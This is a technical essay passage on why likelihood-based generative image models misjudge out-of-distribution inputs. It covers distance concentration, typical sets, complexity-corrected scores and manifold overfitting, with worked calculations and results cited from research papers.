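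Images with independent random pixels satisfy the condition. If every pixel value is uniform between 0 and 1, the squared difference between two values averages 1/6, with a variance of 7/180. The squared distance between two images is the sum of d such terms, so its average grows in proportion to d but its standard deviation only in proportion to √d. For 512 by 512 RGB images, the squared distance averages 786,432/6 = 131,072, with a standard deviation of about 175. The distance averages about 362, with a standard deviation of 0.24, less than 0.1 percent of the average. Among a million random images, the farthest from a new one would be only about 0.6 percent farther away than the nearest.

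Most of the contrast disappears at much lower dimensions. Beyer and colleagues simulated a million uniform points and averaged D_max / D_min over 1,000 queries. On average, the farthest point was around ten million times as far away as the nearest in one dimension, but only four times as far in 20 dimensions.

### Changing the measure of distance

Euclidean distance is one of a family of measures:

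L_p distance = ( Σ |x_i − y_i|^p )^(1/p)

Setting p = 2 gives Euclidean distance, and p = 1 gives Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences. *On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space* (Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim, 2001) analysed the relative contrast, (D_max − D_min) / D_min, for uniform data. For every p, the contrast shrinks as 1/√d, multiplied by √(1/(2p+1)). Smaller p therefore gives more contrast, and the paper recommended Manhattan distance over Euclidean, and fractional values of p over both. In a test with six artificial clusters in 20 dimensions, a standard clustering algorithm classified about 99 percent of points correctly with p = 0.3, compared with 89 percent with p = 2.

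Their formula also limits how much lowering p can help with images. Reducing p from 2 towards 0 multiplies the contrast by at most √5, or about 2.2, while going from 10 dimensions to 786,432 divides it by about 280.

Later work was less favourable to fractional distances. In *Fractional norms and quasinorms do not help to overcome the curse*, Mirkes and Allohibi (2020) confirmed that these distances have more contrast, but found that more contrast did not mean better nearest-neighbour classification. Tyukin, Grechuk and colleagues (2025) then proved in *When fractional quasi p-norms concentrate* that for a broad class of distributions with independent coordinates, including the uniform one, concentration is exponentially fast in d whatever the value of p. They also found that a small enough p does prevent concentration for some distributions that put a lot of probability near zero in each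 coordinate. Some of these exceptions differ only minutely from distributions that concentrate.

### Blank images and hubs

A uniform grey image, in which every value is 0.5, is closer to the random images than they are to one another. The squared difference between 0.5 and a random value averages 1/12, half the average for two random values. The grey image is therefore about √65,536 = 256 from a random image, with a standard deviation of only 0.13. Random images are about 362 from one another, and even the closest of a million would be about 361 away. A nearest-neighbour score would rate the grey image as more normal than any new image from the same source as the training data.

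The factor of one half applies to any data set, not just uniform pixels. The average squared distance from a data point to the mean is half the average squared distance between two independent points. This matters little in two dimensions, because most points in a large sample have neighbours far closer than the mean. When distances concentrate, no point has such close neighbours, and every point is closer to the mean than to any other point.

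A milder form of the effect appears among the data points. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, counted how often each point appears among the k nearest neighbours of the others. The average count is always k, but in high dimensions a few points, called hubs, have very high counts, while others have counts at or near zero. Radovanović et al. measured this imbalance by the skewness of the counts, which is zero for a symmetrical distribution and positive for one with a long tail of high values. For 10,000 uniformly distributed points and k = 5, the skewness rose from 0.121 in 3 dimensions to 1.541 in 20 and 5.445 in 100.

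The random images show how hubs arise. Their squared distances from the centre have a standard deviation of 66. An image whose squared distance from the centre is two standard deviations below average is also about 132 closer, in squared distance, to a typical other image. The squared distances from any one image to the others have a standard deviation of only about 162, so a difference of 132 makes the image much more likely to be among another image's nearest neighbours.

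Points at the opposite extreme are also a problem for a detector. *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, a conference tutorial (Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel, 2012), calls them antihubs. They lie far from most other points, so they resemble outliers when scored by nearest-neighbour distance, although nothing else about them is unusual. The effect is weaker in real data than in simulations. Across 50 real data sets, mostly tables of measurements, gene data and text, Radovanović and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between the number of dimensions and the skewness.

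### Pixel distance and visual similarity

Even a distance with high contrast is useless if it measures the wrong property. Euclidean distance compares each pixel value with the value at the same position in the other image, so it depends heavily on alignment.

If a 512 by 512 RGB image consists of vertical stripes four pixels wide, with values that alternate between 0.25 and 0.75, moving the pattern four pixels sideways swaps the dark and light stripes. A person would hardly notice, but every value changes by 0.5, so the image moves a distance of 443, more than the distance between two random images. If the stripes were wallpaper behind a cat that fills 128 by 128 pixels, replacing the cat with a dog would change at most 49,152 values. Even if every one of them went from 0 to 1, the image would move by only 222.

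Regular stripes are an extreme case, but irregular textures behave similarly. Shifting a photograph of grass by more than the width of a few blades puts it about as far from the original as a different photograph of similar grass would be. If the pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.2, that distance is about 251. The same shift barely changes a photograph of clear sky, because its neighbouring pixels are almost equal.

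A textured photograph has a close neighbour only if the training set contains nearly the same texture in nearly the same position. A smooth picture can be close to a training image just by having similar colours in similar places. A detector can then wrongly flag a familiar animal in long grass and give a low outlier score to an unfamiliar object against a plain background. This problem would remain even if the contrast between near and far distances were unlimited.

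### When distances keep their contrast

Real pixels are not independent, so the condition in the theorem may fail. Beyer and colleagues gave examples where it does. If all the coordinates of each point are equal, the data lie on a diagonal line and remain one-dimensional however many coordinates there are. In their simulations, points on a plane kept roughly the contrast of two-dimensional data even with 100 coordinates. Clustered data also have meaningful neighbours if the query falls inside a cluster, because that cluster is then much closer than the others.

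Enlarging a picture adds coordinates that duplicate existing ones. If we copy each pixel of a 32 by 32 colour image into a 16 by 16 block, d rises from 3,072 to 786,432. Every distance between such images becomes 16 times as large, so the relative gaps between distances do not change. Real high-resolution photographs fall between this case and images with independent pixels, so the pixel count alone cannot determine how strongly distances concentrate.

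Correlation between neighbouring coordinates is not enough to prevent concentration. In another simulation by Beyer and colleagues, each coordinate was half the previous one plus a new random amount, and contrast disappeared almost exactly as it did for independent coordinates. *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful* (Durrant and Kabán, 2009) explains why. It proves the converse of the 1999 theorem, that distances in a large enough sample can concentrate only if the relative variance vanishes. For the relative variance to stay above zero, the sum of the covariances over all pairs of coordinates must grow as fast as d². There are about d² pairs, so a substantial share of them must be correlated, including pairs that are far apart. In a chain like the simulated one, each coordinate is strongly correlated with only a few others, so the sum grows only in proportion to d.

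All the pixels in a photograph are correlated through its overall brightness. Suppose each pixel value is the image's overall brightness plus independent variation with a standard deviation of 0.2. Two 512 by 512 RGB images of equal brightness then lie about 251 apart, while two that differ in brightness by 0.3 lie about 366 apart. This relative difference does not shrink as pixels are added. Distance therefore still separates the images, but only by brightness, and an image's nearest neighbour is another that is equally bright.

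Tests on real data also show that the number of dimensions is a poor predictor of how concentrated distances are. Durrant and Kabán compared collections of text, in which each dimension counts a word, with measurements of gene activity. Distances were well spread in a set of conference papers with 13,649 dimensions. They were much more concentrated in a set of tumour samples with 9,857 dimensions. For every tumour sample, the squared distances to half of the others were within 1.67 times the squared distance to the nearest. The comparison is not quite fair, because there were 1,740 papers and only 25 tumour samples, and a larger collection tends to contain closer neighbours. But they found the same difference in simulations that varied only the share of coordinates carrying a common signal.

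Beyer and colleagues also tested about 13,500 images, each described by 64 numbers summarising its colours. For 85 percent of queries, most of the collection was more than three times as far away as the nearest image. This is far more contrast than 64 independent dimensions would produce, although Beyer and colleagues considered it low compared with two or three dimensions. Colour summaries ignore where things are in the image, so the result does not apply directly to pixel distance.

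### When extra dimensions help a detector

The concentration theorem is about the distances from one query to many data points. A search engine uses these distances to pick the most similar image from a collection. An OOD detector instead compares the score of one input with the scores of others. If a familiar image lies at a distance of about 362 from every training image and an unfamiliar one at about 437, the detector can separate them perfectly, even though neither has a meaningful nearest neighbour.

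*A survey on unsupervised outlier detection in high-dimensional numerical data* (Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel, 2012) treats the concentration of distances and the presence of irrelevant dimensions as separate problems. Their tutorial includes an experiment with one outlier, which had a value of 0.9 in every dimension, among 100,000 random points with values uniform between 0 and 1. The outlier became easier to detect as the number of dimensions increased, because each new dimension was relevant and added evidence that the point was an outlier. With 786,432 dimensions, it would be the image in the last paragraph that lies 437 from the others. That is 75 more than the typical distance between random images, and more than 300 times the standard deviation of those distances.

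Zimek and colleagues then fixed the number of dimensions at 100 and made the outlier unusual in only some of them. The other dimensions added only random variation, and enough of them could hide the outlier. The same happens to a small anomaly in a large image. Suppose a detector scores random images by their average squared distance to the training set, and these scores have a standard deviation of 66. Setting every value in an image to 0.9 raises its score by about 60,000, but setting only a patch of 10 by 10 pixels to 0.9 raises it by about 23, or a third of a standard deviation, which is too little to notice.

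Searching for the unusual patch is also difficult. An image with d values has 2^d subsets of values, and some of them will look strange by chance. If pixel values followed a bell curve, about 0.27 percent would lie more than three standard deviations from their mean, so an ordinary 512 by 512 RGB image would contain around 2,100 such values.

Zimek and colleagues also warn that scores may be so close together that choosing a threshold is almost impossible, even when they rank the outliers correctly. This is less serious for an OOD detector whose developer sets the threshold from the scores of familiar images, since a small gap is enough if it is consistent. Small gaps between scores don't affect AUROC, which depends only on the ranking. The threshold must change with image size, because distances in spaces of different dimension are not comparable.

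Concentration therefore makes consistent differences easier to detect. The grey image, for example, is 106 closer to the random images than they are to one another, a gap of hundreds of standard deviations. A detector that flagged unusually small distances as well as large ones would catch it. An ordinary distance score misses it because every small distance counts as a sign of normality.

### What survives for photographs

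Concentration applies to only part of the variation in photographs. Brightness and large areas of colour change many pixels together, so they keep distances spread out. Fine texture behaves more like independent pixels, which causes a smaller version of the grey-image problem. Suppose two 512 by 512 photographs have the same smooth layout of light and colour, plus unrelated textures with a standard deviation of 0.1. They lie about 125 apart, but the smooth layout without texture lies only about 89 from each. A blurred picture can therefore get a more normal nearest-neighbour score than a sharp one, even if every training image is sharp.

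For a detector that uses the average distance to the training set, the preference for bland images does not depend on independent pixels at all. Let μ be the average of the training images. For any image x,

average of ‖x − y‖² over training images y = ‖x − μ‖² + average of ‖y − μ‖²

The last term is the same for every x, so the detector measures only how far x lies from the average image. SVHN pixels vary less than CIFAR-10 pixels around nearly the same mean, so house numbers should lie closer to CIFAR-10 photographs, on average, than those photographs lie to one another. Swapping the datasets should make the detector work, as it does for likelihoods, because CIFAR-10 photographs should lie farther from the average image than house numbers do.

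The sampling problem also survives, because even a few dozen intrinsic dimensions leave most photographs without a close neighbour in a collection of 50,000.

High ambient dimension alone therefore does not make distance uninformative. The strongest argument for the view is that pixel distance depends much more on alignment, contrast and texture than on what a picture shows. This is a good reason to expect distance scores in pixel space to fail, but it does not explain why density scores fail, because a normalizing flow does not compute distances to its training images.

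## The view that high density is mistaken for high probability

A density score does not account for volume. The probability of drawing an image from a small region is the region's density times its volume, and in thousands of dimensions volumes can differ even more than densities do. A region can therefore have a very high density but almost no probability. If house numbers occupy such a region under a flow trained on CIFAR-10, that would explain why the flow gives them high likelihoods but never generates them.

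Choi and colleagues discussed this idea when they reported the likelihood reversal, but doubted that it fully explained the reversal. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, made it their main explanation and based a detector on it.

### The Gaussian shell

The standard illustration is a Gaussian. Suppose every value in a 512 by 512 RGB image is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The log density of an image x is then

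log p(x) = −(d/2) ln(2π) − ‖x‖²/2

where ‖x‖ is the distance from x to the centre. The density is highest at the centre and falls steadily with distance. But ‖x‖² is a sum of 786,432 independent squares, each of which averages 1, so it is almost always close to 786,432. Samples therefore lie about √786,432 ≈ 887 from the centre, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. More than 99.99 percent of them fall between 884 and 890.

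The log density at a typical sample is about 786,432/2 = 393,216 nats (units of the natural logarithm) lower than at the centre. The difference is only 0.72 bits per dimension, but it makes the density at the centre about 10^170,771 times as high. Even so, sampling practically never produces an image near the centre.

A region of high density can have low probability if its volume is small enough. Halving the radius from 887 multiplies the Gaussian's density by about 10^128,079 but divides the available volume by 2^786,432, or about 10^236,740. Samples near the smaller radius are therefore about 10^108,661 times as rare. If the centre of the Gaussian is a uniform grey image, every sample looks like static rather than plain grey.

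The shell is an example of a typical set. The entropy H of a distribution is the average of −log p(x) over its own samples, and the typical set contains the points where −log p(x) is within some small ε of H. For the Gaussian above, this condition becomes ½ |d − ‖x‖²| ≤ ε, which describes a shell of radius √d. By a general theorem, the average −log p of a long sequence of independent draws is almost certainly close to H. Nalisnick and colleagues extend this result to a single image by treating its many coordinates as the sequence.

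### From the Gaussian to house numbers

This explanation requires a huge difference in volume, but in high dimensions a modest difference in width can produce it. The CIFAR-10 flow assigns a typical house-number image about 10^994 times the density of a typical photograph. For house numbers to make up fewer than one in a million of the flow's samples, their region must be about 10^1,000 times smaller than the photographs' region. In 3,072 dimensions, a region is that much smaller if it is about 2.1 times narrower in every direction.

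In *Understanding the (un)interpretability of natural image distributions using generative models* (2019), Krusinga, Shah and colleagues reached the same conclusion with GANs. They calculated the density of each generated image from the density of its random input and how much the GAN stretches space around that input. They trained a second network to predict this density for any image. With a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, handwritten digits had higher predicted densities than most CIFAR-10 photographs, although such pictures seldom appear in CIFAR-10. When they trained a GAN on MNIST without any 1s, the 1s still had the highest densities of all the digits.

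Krusinga and colleagues argue that these densities may be accurate and that the dense region has a tiny volume. Their experiment can't establish whether the densities are accurate, because a GAN gives zero density to any image it cannot generate exactly. The scores for unfamiliar digits therefore depend on how the second network extrapolates.

### Why house numbers would lie on the inside

In their 2018 paper, Nalisnick and colleagues offered a reason why house numbers would fall in the dense interior. They approximated log p by a quadratic around a point x₀ and averaged it over each dataset. If both datasets have their mean at x₀, the linear terms vanish, which leaves

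average log p on SVHN − average log p on CIFAR-10 ≈ ½ Tr[ ∇² log p(x₀) × (Σ_SVHN − Σ_CIFAR) ]

Each Σ is a covariance matrix, which describes how widely a dataset spreads around the mean. The matrix ∇² log p(x₀) gives the curvature of the log density, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of the product. If log density curves downwards away from x₀, the dataset with the smaller spread has the higher average log density.

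The curvature is easy to calculate for the version of Glow that stretches space equally for every image. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 and variances added up over all 1,024 pixel positions, the three colour channels of SVHN have variances of 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6. The CIFAR-10 figures are 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1. The predicted difference in average log-likelihood is

(1/2σ²) × (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²)

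where σ² is the variance of the flow's Gaussian noise and the α terms come from its trained weights. Squares cannot be negative, so the formula predicts higher likelihoods for SVHN whatever weights training produces. This fits the failure of model averaging and early stopping to remove the reversal. Exchanging the datasets changes the sign, as the experiments also found. Nalisnick and colleagues summarise the result by saying that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10.

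Greying an image moves every pixel value towards 128, which shrinks the variance but leaves the content recognisable. In a test of whether lower variance leads to higher likelihood, greying raised the likelihoods of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. Variance also predicts how the datasets rank by likelihood under the flow trained on ImageNet, where ImageNet has the largest variance and the lowest likelihoods.

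The derivation makes strong assumptions. It treats the means as equal, but they are only roughly so, with differences of up to 38 grey levels at some positions. The quadratic approximation is reliable only near x₀, and real images lie far from x₀. The final formula also leaves out all correlations between pixels. It applies only to flows with constant stretching, but the original Glow stretches different images by different amounts.

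This explanation predicts the direction of the gap better than its size. If the CIFAR-10 model were a Gaussian with independent pixels and the variances above, SVHN would lead by only about 0.13 bits per dimension, but the actual lead was 1.075. Most of the gap must come from something other than the spread of individual pixel values, and the strong correlations between neighbouring pixels are an obvious candidate.

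### Testing for typicality

If normal images belong to the typical set, a detector should flag likelihoods that are too high as well as those that are too low. The 2019 test works on a batch of M images from one source. It averages −log p over the training set to estimate the entropy, then draws 50 random batches of M held-out images and records how far each batch's average −log p is from that estimate. The test flags a new batch if its distance from the estimate exceeds the 99th percentile of those 50 distances.

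The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar batches that the test flagged with Glow. It wrongly flagged at most 2 percent of familiar batches.

| Training data | Unfamiliar images | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
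| ImageNet | SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

Large batches help because averaging cancels the differences between individual images, so even a small gap between two datasets becomes detectable. But a batch must come from a single source, so the method can't be used by an online service that receives one image from each user.

The test fails at any batch size if the two datasets have the same average likelihood. This happened with a Glow model trained on CelebA and tested on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The average likelihood of the CIFAR images was closer to the training average than that of held-out celebrity faces, so no threshold could reject the CIFAR images and accept the faces. A PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST had the same problem with NotMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces, and the test flagged about 1 percent of NotMNIST batches at every batch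 size reported. When the training data was CIFAR-10 and the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, the test flagged only about 20 percent of batches of 150 images.

Nalisnick and colleagues also tried estimating the entropy from model-generated images, as the definition of the typical set requires. Detection generally got worse. With the FashionMNIST flow, the test had flagged every batch of 25 NotMNIST images, but now it flagged none. Real training images are evidently not quite typical of the models trained on them, so the version of the test that works best departs from the theory by estimating the entropy from training images.

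### Single images

Without averaging, a two-sided test is much weaker. *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) scored single images by the distance between their log-likelihood and the average. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.083 to 0.845, but lowered it on CelebA from 0.621 to 0.458, which is worse than random guessing.

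Choi and colleagues instead measured how far an image lies from the theoretical shell after the flow has turned it into noise. In 3,072 dimensions, that shell has a radius of 55.4. The AUROC was 0.744 on SVHN but only 0.229 on CelebA and 0.123 on small ImageNet images, so images from the last two sets tended to lie closer to the shell than CIFAR-10 images did. The flow had mapped CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA to shells with average radii between 42 and 54. A test of distance to the theoretical shell can hardly work if the familiar CIFAR-10 images aren't on it.

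Choi and colleagues had another reason to doubt that typicality was the full explanation. They trained five flows and scored each image by the mean of its five log-likelihoods minus their variance. For a simple Gaussian, this score is highest at the centre, so on that account it should fail as likelihood does, yet it detected SVHN perfectly. Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce this result and found that SVHN's scores overlapped with CIFAR-10's or exceeded them, so it is weak evidence against the typical-set account.

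Researchers have since refined the idea. *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions* (2020) proposes accepting only inputs that are typical for every model in an ensemble. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) describes a test that uses the gradient of the log-likelihood. In the Gaussian example, the gradient's length distinguishes the centre, where it is zero, from the shell, where it is about 887. *SCOPED* (2025), a detector for diffusion models, defines OOD inputs as those outside the typical set.

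### What typicality misses

An image can have exactly the expected likelihood and still be nothing like the training data. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, give a simple example. They take a random point on a circle of radius √2 and repeat its two coordinates until they fill a long vector. The squared entries average 1, so the vector lies exactly on the Gaussian shell. A typicality test accepts it, although independent noise would never repeat like this.

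Something similar should be possible with photographs. Greying an image raises its likelihood, so increasing the contrast of a house-number photograph should lower its likelihood until it matches the CIFAR-10 average, though the picture would still show a house number. Typicality, like density, also depends on the choice of coordinates.

A second objection is that real images may not concentrate in a thin shell. Wang and colleagues knew of proofs of concentration only for special classes of distributions, such as those with concave log density, and natural images need not belong to any of them. Guth and colleagues measured densities of ImageNet images that span a factor of about 10^14,000, whereas the same number of samples from a Gaussian of the same dimension would typically span a factor of less than 10^200.

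A two-sided test must accept this whole range to avoid frequent false alarms, and many unfamiliar images can fall within it. Unlike the centre of the Gaussian, some high-density images do occur in the data. The distinction between density and probability still holds, because it requires only that dense regions can be small. But the images do not lie in a thin shell, which would have made typicality a sharp test of single images.

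### Entropy as the missing term

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain the reversal without any shell. Let Q be the source of the images and P_θ the trained model. Then

average log p_θ over Q = −KL(Q ‖ P_θ) − H(Q)

The KL divergence measures how badly the model fits Q. It is zero for a perfect fit and never negative. The entropy H(Q) measures how unpredictable the images from Q are and does not depend on the model. A detector needs the KL divergence, but the likelihood combines it with the entropy.

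In the 2018 figures, SVHN scores a third of a bit per dimension worse under the CIFAR-10 flow than under its own. Its score under its own flow is an upper limit on its entropy, so the CIFAR-10 flow's poor fit accounts for at least that difference, or about 1,020 bits per image. An effect that large would be a strong warning if a detector could isolate it. But CIFAR-10 test images score even worse under the same flow, mainly because they are less predictable, and this outweighs the effect of the poor fit.

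Even a perfect model of CIFAR-10 could therefore give a simpler dataset a higher average likelihood than CIFAR-10 itself. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show that when the gap between the averages is large compared with the spread of log-likelihoods, the image from the simpler dataset also has the higher likelihood in most pairs made of one image from each dataset.

Their equation holds for any two distributions with densities on the same space, so it does not show that a perfect model would fail on house numbers. If house numbers were impossible under the true CIFAR-10 distribution, a perfect model would give them zero density, and the KL term would be infinite. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem acknowledge that actual models do not behave this way, which suggests poor fit is part of the problem.

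### Subtracting the file size

Serrà and colleagues correct the likelihood of each image for its complexity. They compress the image with an ordinary lossless format and divide the file size in bits by d to get L(x). Their detection score is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x)/d − L(x)

A higher score means an image is more likely to be out-of-distribution. A blank square has a high likelihood but also compresses to a very small file, so its score is no longer especially low.

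The score is a likelihood ratio in disguise. Because only a few images can have short files, a file of n bits corresponds to a probability of 2^(−n). If p₀(x) is the probability that the compressor implies, then

S(x) = (1/d) × log₂ [ p₀(x) / p(x) ]

The score compares a general model of images with one specialised for the training data. If the general model assigns an image a higher likelihood, the image probably came from outside the training distribution. On average, the entropy of Q contributes equally to both log-likelihoods, so it cancels and leaves only the difference between the two models' KL divergences from Q.

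Serrà and colleagues had good reason to suspect that an image's complexity affects its likelihood. Across a dozen datasets, the likelihoods from models trained on CIFAR-10 correlated with compressed image size at about −0.9 or stronger. When they made images of random noise simpler by averaging over larger and larger blocks, the likelihood rose at each step. The table gives AUROC values for a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10.

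| Images scored | Likelihood | File size alone | Corrected score S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | 0.024 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.950 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.414 | 0.863 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.356 | 0.931 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.483 | 0.736 |

File size fails on SVHN in almost exactly the same way as the flow's likelihood. But faces and traffic signs tend to compress better than CIFAR-10 photographs and still have lower likelihoods, so the flow has learned something beyond simplicity, and the subtraction reveals it.

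The correction has limits. The familiar set was CIFAR-10's training images, and even CIFAR-10's test images had an AUROC of 0.618 against them, so part of the 0.736 on CIFAR-100 probably reflects overfitting. The choice of compressor also matters. For FashionMNIST against MNIST, the AUROC was 0.997 with FLIF but 0.493 with JPEG2000. Wang and colleagues found that the correction failed completely in one case, where an autoregressive model had to separate the familiar images from slightly more complex synthetic ones.

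### Whether the model is wrong at all

Wang and colleagues asked whether a model whose likelihood fails to detect unfamiliar images could still contain the information needed to detect them. Their test uses an autoregressive model to predict each pixel value from the earlier ones, subtracts the prediction from the actual value and rescales the error. For images from the training distribution, an accurate model's errors should be white noise, uncorrelated with one another. For unfamiliar images, the errors should be correlated. The score adds up the squared correlations between errors at fixed vertical distances in the image.

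With a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, likelihood had an AUROC of 0.16 on SVHN, compared with 0.69 for the two-sided test and 0.83 for the white-noise test. On CelebA, the white-noise test reached 0.97. But with TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet) as the training data, the white-noise test scored only 0.62 on SVHN, against 0.93 for the two-sided test.

Wang and colleagues also replaced the neural network with a single Gaussian fitted to the pixel values and their correlations. Its likelihood had an AUROC of 0.02 on SVHN, while the white-noise test on the same model reached 0.95. The reversal therefore doesn't require a neural network. They conclude that the reversal is not clear evidence that a model's densities are wrong, or miscalibrated.

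They then treated a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 as the true source, so that they could check the densities, and trained other models on 80,000 of its samples. To make unfamiliar images, they set half of the VAE's code to zero, which moves it towards the dense centre of the Gaussian. The VAE assigned these images higher densities, so an accurate model should do the same. PixelCNN++ did, but an energy-based model, which learns density without fixing its overall scale, separated the two groups less than it should have. Low likelihoods for unfamiliar images therefore don't always indicate a better model.

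This supports the view that high density can be correct, but only for images designed to have it. Nobody knows the true density of a house number under the CIFAR-10 distribution. The white-noise test cannot measure it, because the test uses only the model's average predictions and simple correlations between their errors. Wang and colleagues found that the test's AUROC with PixelCNN++ fell to 0.58 on CIFAR-100 classes that do not overlap with CIFAR-10 and differ from it mainly in content. The AUROC was 0.84 when they applied the test to a VAE's reconstruction errors.

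## The view that thin, low-dimensional regions collect high density

A region can be long and wide but have almost no volume because it is thin, like a sheet of paper. If images lie near surfaces with far fewer dimensions than pixel space, as the manifold hypothesis holds, a model can assign very high density to the thin layer around such a surface. Kamkari and colleagues argue that flows and diffusion models do this around images of house numbers. They argue that these images vary in fewer ways than CIFAR-10 photographs, so the layer around them is thin in more directions, and even a tiny probability gives it very high density.

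### Density without a ceiling

Suppose all the data lie on a curve of length 1 in a plane, and a model spreads its probability evenly over a strip around the curve. The density is 10 if the strip is 0.1 wide and 1,000 if it is 0.001 wide. The total probability is always 1, so the density grows without limit as the strip gets thinner.

In d-dimensional pixel space, the layer around an m-dimensional surface is thin in d − m directions, so halving its thickness multiplies the density by 2^(d−m). For 512 by 512 RGB images with m = 43, the top of Pope and colleagues' range for ImageNet, that factor is about 10^236,727.

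Training maximises the average log-likelihood, so it favours ever thinner layers, even if the model is wrong about which images on the surface are common. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues call this manifold overfitting. For example, a model of 32 by 32 colour images with m = 26 might place all but a millionth of its probability on parts of the surface where no real images occur. It would lose about 20 bits of log-likelihood per image compared with a correct model of the same thickness, but halving its thickness would gain 3,046. Held-out images lie on the same surface, so the mistake can't be detected from their likelihoods.

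Adding noise to the training data makes the problem milder. In *One-Line-of-Code Data Mollification Improves Optimization of Likelihood-based Generative Models*, Tran, Michiardi and colleagues (2023) add heavy random noise at the start of training and gradually remove it. This improved the images that flows and VAEs generated, while a small constant amount of noise brought no particular benefit. However, the data again lie in an infinitely thin region once all the noise is gone.

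In practice, image models do have a density limit, because modellers add noise of about one grey level to whole-number pixel values. On data prepared this way, no model can average below 0 bits per dimension, the score it would get by putting all its probability on a single image. That limit is about 10^3,200 times the density the 2018 flow assigns to an average CIFAR-10 test image, so density can still spike far above typical values.

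### Why the instability is unavoidable

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues proved that a better training method cannot remove the problem. Suppose that real images lie on a set M with zero volume in pixel space. Take a series of models with densities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on over the whole space, whose samples become indistinguishable from real images as the series continues. Then, as t grows,

lim inf p_t(x) = 0 for almost every x outside M and its edges

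and

max of p_t within distance ε of x → ∞ for every x in M and every ε > 0.

The first line means that the density repeatedly gets arbitrarily close to zero at points away from the images. The second means that the density becomes arbitrarily large on the images or right beside them.

The second line follows from a short argument. A small ball around a real image x contains a fixed amount of probability, c. Because M has no volume, we can enclose the part of M inside the ball in a region whose volume v is as small as we like. Models that approach the true distribution must eventually place about c of their probability in that region, so their average density there is about c/v, which grows without limit as v shrinks.

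The argument does not depend on how the models are trained. A penalty on extreme densities, for example, would either fail to remove them or prevent the model from learning the distribution. M need not be a manifold either, so the result also covers unions of manifolds and Wang and Wang's joined pieces of different dimensions. Flows have a related difficulty because they must map full-dimensional noise onto a thin set. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues cite experiments in which computers could not accurately invert trained flows, although flows are invertible by design.

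The theorem does not rule out high densities on house numbers, even though they lie outside the set of CIFAR-10 images. It applies to "almost every" point, which allows exceptions with zero total volume, and house numbers would be such an exception if they lay on a thin surface of their own. A series of models could approach the true CIFAR-10 distribution while the models' density on house numbers grew without bound, as long as the probability near that surface shrank to zero more slowly than the volume it occupied.

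### A mixture with a dense, improbable component

Kamkari and colleagues illustrate this with a model in three dimensions, a mixture of two Gaussians whose centres are far apart:

p(x) = (1 − δ) × N(x; μ_in, diag(σ², σ², ε²)) + δ × N(x; μ_out, diag(ε², σ², ε²))

The first Gaussian represents familiar data. It has a wide spread σ in two directions and a small thickness ε in the third, so it is nearly a flat disc. The second represents OOD data and has a small weight δ. It is wide in only one direction, so it is nearly a line. The table shows the result for σ = 1, ε = 10^−4 and δ = 10^−3.

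| | Familiar component | OOD component |
|---|---|---|
| Wide directions | 2 | 1 |
| Share of the probability | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Density at the centre | 634 | 6,349 |
| Volume (probability divided by density) | 1.6 × 10^−3 | 1.6 × 10^−7 |

The OOD component has ten times the density of the familiar one, but only about one sample in a thousand comes from it. A detector that flags low-density samples as OOD would have an AUROC of about 0.08, close to real results for CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

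The ratio of the two central densities is δ/(1 − δ) × σ/ε, so for small δ the OOD component is denser whenever ε < σδ. If familiar data have k more wide directions than OOD data, the ratio becomes approximately

δ × (σ/ε)^k

With the same σ and ε and a gap of ten dimensions, an OOD component with a weight of 10^−30 would still be 10^10 times as dense as the familiar one. In 512 by 512 RGB images, a gap of 10,000 dimensions would be 1.3 percent of the total. Even if the wide directions were only 50 times as wide as the thin ones, that gap would multiply the density ratio by about 10^16,990.

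The same reasoning gives a rule for the probability near any image x:

probability near x ≈ p(x) × volume, where volume is proportional to ε^d × (σ/ε)^m

Here m is the local intrinsic dimension at x. The probability is substantial only if both the density and the dimension are high enough. This is a heuristic, because a real model does not have a single spread and a single thickness. Kamkari and colleagues support it by showing that the local dimension determines how quickly the probability inside a small ball grows with the ball's radius.

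### Both halves of the puzzle

If images of house numbers resemble the OOD component, the thinness of their region explains both why the model assigns them high likelihood and why they don't appear in its samples.

For the same reason, requiring a density to integrate to one does not prevent the failure. A spike that holds a millionth of the probability lowers the log-likelihood of each training image by about 0.0000014 bits, so training barely penalizes the spike, however high it is.

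The explanation works in only one direction. If we swap the shapes in the example so that familiar data form the line and OOD data the disc, an OOD weight of 10^−3 gives a density ratio of about 10^−7. To match the density of the familiar data, the OOD component would need 99.99 percent of the probability, so the model would generate almost only OOD data. A model that produces good samples can therefore give very high densities to images simpler than its training data, but not to more complex ones. This fits the experiments in which flows trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 lower likelihoods than SVHN.

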